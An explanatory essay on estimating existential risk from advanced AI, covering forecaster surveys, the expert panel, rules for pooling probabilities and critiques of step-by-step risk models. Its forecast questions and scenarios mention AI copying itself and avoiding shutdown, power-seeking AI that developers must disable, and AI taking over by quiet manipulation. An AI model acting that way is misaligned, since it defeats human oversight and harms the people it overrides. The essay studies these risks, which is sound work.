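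The follow-up survey asked about extinction without naming a cause, so its figures may include extinctions unrelated to AI. Samotsvety's question covered existential catastrophes of every kind, including those in which people misuse AI, which should make its estimate higher. But these differences in wording are unlikely to explain all of the gap between 6% and 38%, a tenfold difference in odds.

A shared background explains some of the difference. Six of the eleven had been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined, and the combined estimate of the other five was 23%. That is still almost four times the Good Judgment figure, but if the group dropped the highest and lowest answers here too, the 23% is based on only three people's answers.

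Most of Samotsvety's members had also read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report. They had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings, and about five had some expertise in AI. The member who ran the survey had expected a lot of scepticism and was surprised that nearly everyone gave at least a 5% chance of AI disempowering humanity by 2070. But looking closely at the arguments does not make all good forecasters this worried. Good Judgment's superforecasters had also worked through Carlsmith's premises, and they remained much less worried.

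### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a smaller project on AI risk alone, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly what they disagree about. The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 concerned participants, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had suggested the concerned experts.

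Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and talking online and on video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Their median probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were:

| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptical group's at the start and about 170 times at the end. Persuasion can't explain all of this small change, because many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates.

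The institute concludes that neither lack of effort nor misunderstanding explains much of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger doubts that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when up to 100 had not. The concerned group began the account of its own position with the claim that humanity survives only if many things go right, some of them unlikely. One reader noticed that the sceptics left this claim out when they summarised the concerned position. The claim is about the default outcome, which Soares and Carlsmith also dispute, so the sceptics may have missed, or thought unimportant, the point that mattered most to their opponents.

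### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry both groups, but if there were none by 2030, the concerned participants would be reassured, because AI would have improved for years without showing abilities they expected.

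The sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 0.1%. They therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question, although they agreed that a "yes" would be alarming.

The answers to other questions would mainly change one group's estimates. The concerned participants cared about progress in alignment research and whether major powers would go to war by 2030, perhaps because a war would speed up investment in AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group would learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or many of the usual measures of AI ability, so impressive new systems were unlikely to settle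 the disagreement by themselves.

The institute calculated that one of the top questions would, on average, close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap. This is disappointing but not very surprising, because if both sides had known of a question that would probably bring them together by 2030, they would already have had reason to move closer.

### Agreement over a thousand years

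The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked a broader question: whether AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population, or very low human wellbeing within the next 1,000 years. The concerned participants gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%.

The wider range of outcomes may explain part of this agreement. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk, it would imply about a 2.7% chance of such an outcome by 2100, more than twenty times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe by then. So they either expected most of the danger to come later or thought that most of these bad outcomes would fall short of existential catastrophe, and probably both.

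There is good evidence that timing matters. Both groups thought that "powerful AI", which outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields, would probably exist by 2100. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance and the concerned participants 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

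The tournament's follow-up survey shows a milder version of the same pattern. Among respondents, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters' (2% against 0.225%). Assuming AGI by 2070, it was six times as high (6% against 1%), and with the deadline for extinction extended to 2200, it was only a little over twice as high (7% against 3%).

It is therefore hard to turn the sceptics' 0.12% into an estimate of the risk given superintelligence. Dividing it by their 90% for powerful AI gives about 0.13%, but that is the risk given AI that does most cognitive work better than people, which may still be far from superintelligence. A median date of 2450 suggests that the sceptics thought superintelligence unlikely this century. A sceptic who gave it a 4% chance by 2100, and thought the whole 0.12% came from it, would put the risk given superintelligence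 by 2100 at 3%. The institute lists the sceptics' expectations about when superintelligence will arrive as a question for further research.

### Searching for better questions with conditional trees

The best questions from the collaboration would close so little of the gap that a systematic way to find better ones would help. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that the institute developed between 2022 and 2023. An interviewer first asks an expert for the probability that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The expert then names an event that has at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate a lot. The tree branches on whether the event happens, with a new estimate on each branch, and the expert can add further events from there.

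The value of a question depends on how likely its answer is to change someone's estimate, as well as how large the change could be. Suppose you put the risk at 10%. You think there is a 20% chance of an accident that would raise your estimate to 30%, and you would lower your estimate to 5% if the accident didn't happen. On average, learning the answer would move your estimate by 8 percentage points. An event that would raise your estimate to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening would move it by an average of only 1.6 points, because you would nearly always get the answer you expected.

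The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled forecasters ("superforecasters") and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their view. The table compares the five most informative questions from a tested selection with the five most informative of ten popular questions from forecasting websites. A question would score 100% if it were as informative as learning directly whether AI causes extinction.

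| From the interviews | Score | From forecasting websites | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | An effort to align superintelligence succeeds | 0.28% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights | 3.55% | AI passes a strict Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 0.14% |
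| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Governments restrict computing power | 0.13% |

The question about basic rights covers events such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

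Even so, the best score was just over 6%, so answering any one of these questions would leave nearly all of the uncertainty. The scores also come from only eight people, most of whom were relatively sceptical about AI risk and had to make some judgments very quickly. The experts put more weight on whether developers had managed to align advanced AI. Waiting for the answer to the highest-scoring question is also uncomfortable, because the sceptics' clearest evidence would be a disaster that had already killed many people.

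### The expert panel of 2026

The institute now repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about a global catastrophe caused by AI under two scenarios for 2030. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

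| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve for 2030 and by five for the later dates. The experts who gave reasons mostly agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

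To find AI's share of the total risk, the institute divided each expert's estimate for AI by the same expert's estimate for all causes and took the median of the results. This avoids the error of dividing one group median by another. The answers still depend on how experts classify catastrophes with mixed causes. Some gave AI a large share because they thought it was becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while others regarded war and pandemics as largely separate dangers.

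These experts seem less worried than those in the 2022 tournament, whose median was 12% by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The two groups of experts differ, so this doesn't show that opinion has shifted. Experts and superforecasters on the panel agree that AI will probably do serious damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

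Combining the two conditional estimates into one unconditional estimate requires the probability of each scenario, which the panel doesn't provide. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to reality. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen, but changed the wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. Someone certain that progress would be slow would also have answered 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

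### From rapid progress to superintelligence

The rapid scenario requires more than AGI, because it compares AI with the best humans and includes physical tasks. It still falls short of superintelligence, which would be far better than the best humans. Experts answering the same question may therefore have very different futures in mind. Some may expect AI at this level to improve itself and become superintelligent within months, while others may think it would stay near the best human level for decades.

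The slow scenario doesn't rule out superintelligence either, because it only describes AI in 2030. An expert could accept it and still expect superintelligence in 2060. The 2% and 10% are therefore not estimates of the risk without and with superintelligence, respectively.

We can estimate what the 10% would imply. In the rapid scenario, the total risk is the risk with superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it arrives, plus the risk without it multiplied by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose an expert puts the total risk at the panel's 10% and the risk without superintelligence at 2%.

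| Chance that rapid progress leads to superintelligence by 2100 | Implied risk of global catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 30% | 29% |

An expert who thinks superintelligence makes a catastrophe more likely should estimate the risk given superintelligence to be at least as high as the total risk. If they give 10% for the rapid scenario, they should therefore give at least 10% for the case where rapid progress leads to superintelligence. The size of the difference depends on a probability that the survey didn't collect.

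These figures are also for global catastrophe, not existential catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for global catastrophe. If the same ratio held for the panel, its 10% would correspond to a 2.5% risk of extinction. The risk of existential catastrophe would also include a permanent AI takeover that killed few people, which could easily be more likely than extinction.

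## Rules for combining different people's probabilities

Tournaments and panels leave people's estimates far apart, so anyone who wants a single figure for a group has to pool them, which means combining them by a rule. Suppose five people put the probability of existential catastrophe, given superintelligence, at 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 95%. The rules in common use give very different results:

| Rule | Pooled probability |
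|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 32% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 22% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds without the highest and lowest answers (Samotsvety's rule) | 15% |
| Median | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by a factor of 1.73 | 9% |
| Odds multiplied together | 0.1% |

The rules differ because they make different assumptions about why the five people disagree.

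### The arithmetic mean

For n people with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the mean is

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

In the example this is 161/5 = 32.2%. The two highest answers contribute 29 of those 32.2 percentage points.

The mean is exactly right if one of the five has the correct probability and we have no idea which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the overall probability of catastrophe is the sum of each person's chance of being right times their estimate. If some people seem more likely to be right than others, they get larger weights:

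P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights sum to 1.

The result rises to 43% if the person at 95% gets twice as much weight as each of the others, and falls to 27% if the person at 1% gets the double weight instead.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) discusses a second argument for the mean. Suppose a group wants its probability for any event to depend only on its members' probabilities for that event, and wants to keep any opinion that all its members share. If there are more than two possible outcomes, only a mean, weighted or not, meets both conditions. Conveniently, the group's probabilities for extinction and for permanent disempowerment then add up to its probability that one or the other happens. Dietrich and List think this argument supports the mean as a fair procedure, but they doubt that the mean makes good use of what the members know.

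Random error also distorts the mean. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains that because the probability scale is compressed at both ends, errors tend to push the average towards 50%. Suppose two people should both say 1%, but one says 10% and the other 0.1%. Their mean is 5%, five times too high, while the geometric mean of their odds is 1%. But if one of the two is right and we can't tell which, 5% is the correct answer. So we can't choose a rule from the numbers alone.

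### The median

The median of the five answers is 10%. It doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so it is useful when some answers may be careless, exaggerated or based on a misreading of the question.

The median works badly for a divided group. If the person at 10% moved to 50%, the median would jump to 50% even though nobody else changed their mind. When two camps are the same size, one extra person on either side can determine the median.

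Trimming, which removes some of the highest and lowest answers before averaging, is a compromise between the mean and the median. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, tested it on forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. Enough trimming almost eliminated the harm from bias when they averaged untrained forecasters' probabilities, but made almost no difference for superforecasters. They also found no principled way to decide in advance how much to trim.

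### The geometric mean of odds

To use this rule, convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root and convert back:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and P = O/(1 + O).

The five people's odds are 1/99, 1/19, 1/9, 1 and 19. Their product is 1/891, and its fifth root is about 1/3.9, which is a probability of about 20%. Averaging the log-odds gives the same result. The answers of 5% and 95% cancel out because they are equally far from 50%, and the answer of 50% has odds of 1, so the product depends only on the 1% and 10% answers. Taking the fifth root then moves the result back towards 50%.

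The weighted version raises each person's odds to the power of their weight. Doubling the weight of the person at 95% gives a combined probability of 34%, and doubling that of the person at 1% gives 13%.

Some writers average the probabilities geometrically instead. The geometric mean is 12% for the five probabilities of catastrophe and 46% for the five probabilities of survival. Rescaling these two figures to sum to 100% again gives a 20% probability of catastrophe. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, shows algebraically that the two methods are the same.

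The main theoretical argument for this rule is that it gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after they learn something new. For example, if everyone agrees that a new finding doubles the odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds double either way.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 34% | 34% |
| Arithmetic mean | 49% | 39% |

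Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List point out that without it, someone could influence a group's conclusion by choosing when to reveal a piece of evidence.

The argument assumes that everyone's weight stays fixed. If we use the mean because we think one of the five is right, the new finding should also change our view of which one. The finding is more likely if a catastrophe is coming, so the more pessimistic people gave it a higher probability in advance and should gain weight. Once we adjust the weights, the mean gives 49% in either order.

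With more than two outcomes, the geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which three experts each assign 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but the answer then depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose one person gives 9% to extinction and 1% to permanent disempowerment, while another gives 5% and 45%. Pooling their totals of 10% and 50% gives a 25% risk of catastrophe. Pooling extinction, disempowerment and survival separately, then rescaling, gives 17%. The arithmetic mean is 30% either way.

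### Extremising and multiplying odds

A mean or median can't be higher than the highest estimate or lower than the lowest, which is a flaw when people have separate evidence. In an example from Dietrich and List, every expert on a climate panel starts with a much lower probability for an event, sees different private evidence, and raises the probability to 90%. Someone who saw all the evidence should be more than 90% sure.

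Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, cite both theory and data showing that averages of forecasts tend to be underconfident. Extremising corrects for this by pushing the pooled value away from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

O(extremised) = O^a.

Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived an extremising factor of about 1.73 for large groups, assuming that each extra forecast adds less information than the one before. Applying this factor to the five answers lowers the estimate from 20% to 9%, while a factor of 2.5 lowers it from 20% to 3%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, attribute the need to extremise to differences in forecasters' information. There is much less reason to extremise when forecasters all know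 the same things.

A stronger rule multiplies the odds without taking a root. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call it Upco. For two people with probabilities p and q, the result is

P = pq/(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If two people both say 80%, each has odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying those odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%. Easwaran and colleagues call this strengthening "synergy". *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes a result that explains why synergy can be reasonable. When the opinions are about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own.

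For our five people, multiplying the odds gives 1 to 891, or 0.1%, which is a tenth of the lowest answer. This is the same as extremising the geometric mean by a factor of five. The result is so low because the rule, in this form, assumes that everyone started at 50%, so it treats an answer of 5% or 10% as strong evidence of safety.

Suppose they all started at 4% instead. Answers of 5% and 10% are then mild evidence of danger, and the answer of 95% means that someone found evidence that multiplied the odds by 456. To combine their evidence, we divide each person's odds by the starting odds, multiply the results together, and multiply by the starting odds once. The pooled probability is now 99.7%. Extremising also depends on the starting point. A factor of 1.73 gives 9% if we push away from 50%, but 49% if we push away from 4%. Since people disagree about the right starting point for AI risk,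 they also disagree about which direction to extremise.

It can be hard to tell whether people have separate evidence. Easwaran and colleagues describe two workers who sort chicks by sex and are looking at the same chick. One is 70% sure it is male and the other is 90% sure. They may be responding to different cues that neither can put into words. AI experts who have read the same essays could likewise be drawing on different experience. But to the extent that their estimates come from the same arguments, multiplying their odds counts those arguments several times. Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule only as a useful shortcut and say it won't give reasonable results in every case.

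### How the rules perform on resolved questions

Researchers can test these rules on questions whose answers are now known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score, written here so that lower is also better, penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

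*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared ways of combining forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The rule it proposed, an extremised geometric mean of odds, beat several widely used alternatives. Even without extremising, the geometric mean beat the arithmetic mean and the median.

The researcher Jaime Sevilla compared the rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus:

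| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Logarithmic score, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremised away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| The same, extremised away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

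The geometric mean does better than the arithmetic mean in every column, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improves the Brier score about twice as much as switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean. The scores in the last two rows are somewhat inflated, because Sevilla chose the factors for extremising away from 50% because they worked well on these questions, and nobody knew beforehand that 36% of the questions would turn out "yes". In an earlier test on 847 Metaculus questions, extremising by a factor of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score but worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386.

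The 2022 analysis by Satopää and colleagues helps explain these results. When untrained forecasters' probabilities were averaged, cancelling random error improved their Brier score by 0.07, but added bias and lost information worsened it by 0.02. Averaging on a stretched scale, much like log-odds, removed nearly all of the added bias. A more complex rule, which estimates how much of a disagreement comes from separate information and extremises accordingly, did best overall. But it did worse than the stretched average when nearly all the forecasters belonged to the same team, because people who had already shared their information disagreed mostly because of error.

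Complex rules can also fit past data too closely. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that the arithmetic mean often beats them for this reason.

The ranking of these rules can reverse for machine forecasts. Douven pooled ten large language models' answers to 94 questions that were resolved after the models' training data ended. The Brier scores were 0.312 for the mean, 0.343 for the median and 0.360 for the geometric mean of odds, all worse than always answering 50%. The models were often confidently wrong, so the mean did best because it pulled their forecasts most strongly towards 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested a more accurate system and found that the mean, trimmed mean and median of ten forecasts all clearly beat a single forecast. A statistical correction to the pooled forecast improved it further. The best rule therefore depends on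 whether the forecasters are too confident or not confident enough, and nobody knows which is true of people who estimate the risk from superintelligence.

### Toby Ord's objections

Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default rule. Ord objected that it can lead to bad decisions. In one of his examples, you choose between something worth 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with a probability that one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. Using the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities, the gamble is worth about 25, so you should take it. Using the geometric mean of odds, it is worth only about 5, which is less than the 10 you could have for certain.

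Suppose the second expert says one in a billion instead. The mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls so far that the gamble wouldn't be worth taking even if the prize were 500,000. Ord finds this absurd when one of only two experts thinks there is a 10% chance of winning.

One reply was that a good forecaster who gives a one-in-a-billion chance, and would bet accordingly, probably knows something decisive. Ord agreed that this might be true of careful forecasters, but said scientists often calculate a tiny probability from a model and report it as their own, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

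The mean isn't always right either. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%. It should last 10 years on average if the first is right and 1,000 if the second is, so if we weight them equally, its expected lifetime is 505 years. The mean probability implies about 20 years, and the geometric mean about 100. Both are too low because each year the institution survives is evidence for the second expert, and a single fixed probability can't reflect that. Ord recommends working out the consequences of each estimate first and then averaging those.

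He also shows that no rule can work from the estimates alone. Three players, A, B and C, are dealt a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately tell you that C has a 50% chance of winning. Either of them would have said 0% if they had the king, so C must have it, and the right answer is 100%. Every average gives 50%, and multiplying the odds, even from the correct starting point of one in three, gives only 67%, because A's and B's evidence isn't independent.

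Sevilla partly accepted the criticism. He now recommends the mean for estimates that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, and the geometric mean for estimates from people who have already weighed all the considerations.

### Why the tests say little about superintelligence

The tests used questions very unlike the question of AI risk. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers of the geopolitical tournament chose questions that were generally due to resolve within a year and had reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. When individual forecasts stay in that range, the arithmetic and geometric means usually differ by less than three percentage points, but for our five people they differ by twelve percentage points.

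As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, scoring rules also barely penalise forecasters for exaggerating small risks, so the tests can't show which rule best combines estimates of such risks.

Averaging improved the tournament forecasts mainly because forecasters made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. People who estimate AI risk often belong to camps that share assumptions, such as that disaster is the default outcome, or that survival is. If a camp's assumption is wrong, all its members are wrong in the same direction, and including more of them in the average doesn't correct the error. People who estimate AI risk have also read many of the same arguments, so they resemble the forecasters who worked in teams, for whom extremising was least useful.

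In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics ended with a median of 0.12% and the concerned participants with 20%. The mean of these figures is 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. If the camps disagree because one of them is wrong about how advanced AI will behave, 1.7% is a poor compromise, since it is far from what either camp's assumptions imply. Even someone who gave the concerned camp only a 10% chance of being right, and the sceptics 90%, would get a weighted mean of 2.1%.

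### Choosing a rule

For a decision about AI risk, the weighted mean seems the best starting point, with each camp weighted by how likely it is to be right. The median is better for reporting what a typical member of a group thinks, provided the spread is reported too. The geometric mean of odds suits considered forecasts from people whose errors are mostly independent, and extremising suits forecasts from people who share a known starting point but have separate evidence. People face the same choice of method when they pool estimates for each step of an argument, or count their own estimate as one among many.

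Anyone who uses the geometric mean also needs to check for answers close to 0% or 100%, because a single one can dominate the result:

| Change to the five answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 10% | 20% |
| 1% becomes 0.001% | 32% | 10% | 6% |
| 1% becomes 0% | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| 95% becomes 99.9% | 33% | 10% | 36% |

A single answer of 0% forces the geometric mean to zero, and a single answer of 100% forces it to 100%. If a group contains both, the mean is undefined. In their 2022 analysis, Satopää and colleagues avoided a similar problem by changing every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. That does little harm when most sensible answers are between 10% and 90%, but for AI risk the difference between 1% and 0.001% is part of the dispute. At least one in twenty of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 answered 0% to the general question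 about extinction or disempowerment, so a geometric mean of their answers would depend on the number the analyst substituted for those zeros.

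## Combining experts step by step

The pooling rules above start from each person's overall probability. If people have also estimated the probability of each step toward a catastrophe, an analyst can combine their estimates at each step instead. Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), also published under the pseudonym Froolow, does this for the risk that an out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe, given that someone builds AGI. Bates's headline estimate is about 1.6%, and the essay mainly argues that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

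Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, whose own estimate was 15%. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in Open Philanthropy's contest, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

### Drawing one answer for each step

Bates searched online forums for arguments that put a probability on every step, and asked readers for more in *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates*, but found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. So Bates kept Carlsmith's structure, with three changes to fit the contest question. Bates removed the feasibility step, because the question assumed AGI, and the requirement that the catastrophe happen by 2070. Bates also added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic.

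Bates then surveyed readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the 42 who answered, 14 called themselves at least marginally expert. The figures below are geometric means of odds, except in the seventh row, which gives products.

| Step, given those above | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
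| Aligned systems are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows until AGI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six averages** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
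| **Overall risk, when asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

Multiplying the averages hides how much people disagreed at each step. To keep that disagreement, Bates ran a simulation:

1. Pick one respondent's answer to the first step at random.
2. Do the same for each of the other steps, so that the six answers usually come from different people.
3. Multiply the six answers to get the risk in one simulated world.
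4. Repeat 5,000 times.

About 51% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while around 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds in all 5,000 worlds, converted back into a probability. The arithmetic mean of the risks is 9.65%.

Low results are common because a high draw can't offset a low one. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

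### The median and mean of a product

Two steps are enough to show the effect. Suppose that experts are evenly split between 5%, 50% and 95% on each step, so both the mean and the median answer are 50%. If we draw the two answers independently, these nine products are equally likely:

| | Second step 5% | Second step 50% | Second step 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First step 5%** | 0.25% | 2.5% | 4.75% |
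| **First step 50%** | 2.5% | 25% | 47.5% |
| **First step 95%** | 4.75% | 47.5% | 90.25% |

The mean of the nine products is 25%, which is 50% × 50%. The median is 4.75%, less than a fifth of the mean, because one low answer is enough to make a product low. The geometric mean of odds gives about 11%.

Someone who doesn't know which of these nine worlds they are in should put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, even though most of the worlds are fairly safe.

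### Which average is the probability?

The same goes for Bates's simulation. If there is an even chance that the risk is 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe is 18%, and calling the two possibilities "worlds" doesn't change that. The 5% of simulated worlds with a risk of at least 50% alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, which is more than the whole headline estimate. If each simulated world is equally likely to be ours, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe is worth $9.65, rather than the $1.60 implied by the headline estimate.

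Zach Stein-Perlman commented under Schukraft's announcement that the headline should have been this mean. The choice mattered for the original contest, because 1.6% was under the 3% limit for the top prize, but 9.65% was over the 7% limit for a smaller one.

Taking uncertainty into account hardly changes the arithmetic mean, although Bates presents the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the result of doing so. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers to each step gives 9.74%, almost exactly what the simulation gives.

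In replies to readers, Bates expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and said the distribution mattered more than any single average. Nearly all of the 5,000 results come from combinations of answers that no single respondent gave, and the essay treats them as worlds we might live in. The geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool forecasts, so it would be easier to defend if the results were forecasts from 5,000 people.

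The headline estimate also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. Bates had already changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. A reader suggested also dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, which raised the geometric mean to around 7%. Bates accepted that this was an important limitation.

### Varying the uncertainty in Analytica

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built in the visual modelling program Analytica. Users can enter their own probability for each premise or select those of Carlsmith's reviewers. They can also replace each number with a range of values that reflects how much the reviewers disagreed. The modellers fitted a bell curve to the log-odds of the reviewers' answers for each premise. Half of the resulting estimates of total risk are below 1%, and a tenth are above about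 15%.

The most useful test starts from Carlsmith's own 5% and gradually adds uncertainty to every premise. The median falls to about 0.75%, but the mean barely moves. The modellers explain this with an identity. For two uncertain quantities x and y, with E meaning the average,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if x and y tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. The model draws each premise independently, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages, however wide the ranges are. The average of the product did fall very slightly when the modellers widened the ranges, because they held each premise's median fixed. It would not have changed if they had held the means fixed instead.

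The median is the wrong measure of risk because it can change with how much we know about AI, even if the danger is the same. Uncertainty lowers the median risk if we describe catastrophe as needing several steps, but raises it if we describe survival that way. Suppose survival requires two successes, and experts split between 5%, 50% and 95% on each, as in the example above. The median chance of survival is then 4.75%, so the median risk is 95.25%, although the mean risk is 75%.

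The modellers also explain why the method works for the problem it came from. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used it in 2018 to ask why we see no alien civilisations when standard estimates imply that there should be many. They wanted to know how likely it was that there were none, which can't be read from the average number of civilisations. Bates quotes Scott Alexander's illustration, in which God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone. When the uncertain quantity is itself the probability of a catastrophe, however, its average is the overall probability that the catastrophe happens.

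Users of the Analytica model can also give weight to broader considerations, such as the poor record of futurists or the comparison between AI and a second intelligent species. Workshop participants who discussed the model suggested weighting these equally with Carlsmith's argument. They also found the later premises hard to estimate, because each covers very different scenarios. For example, an AI might take over by quiet manipulation without first causing a trillion dollars of damage, and some misaligned systems might face aligned ones already deployed for defence. The scenario affects several premises at once, but independent draws don't account for that.

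### When pessimism runs through every step

A reader of Bates's essay imagined two forecasters whom we trust equally. One gives 10% to each of six steps, and the other gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, so the mean is 47%. If we instead pick one forecaster's answer at random for each step, independently of the other steps, the mean falls to 2.6% and the median to about 0.1%. Most of the simulated worlds combine about three answers from each forecaster, a mixture that neither of them believes.

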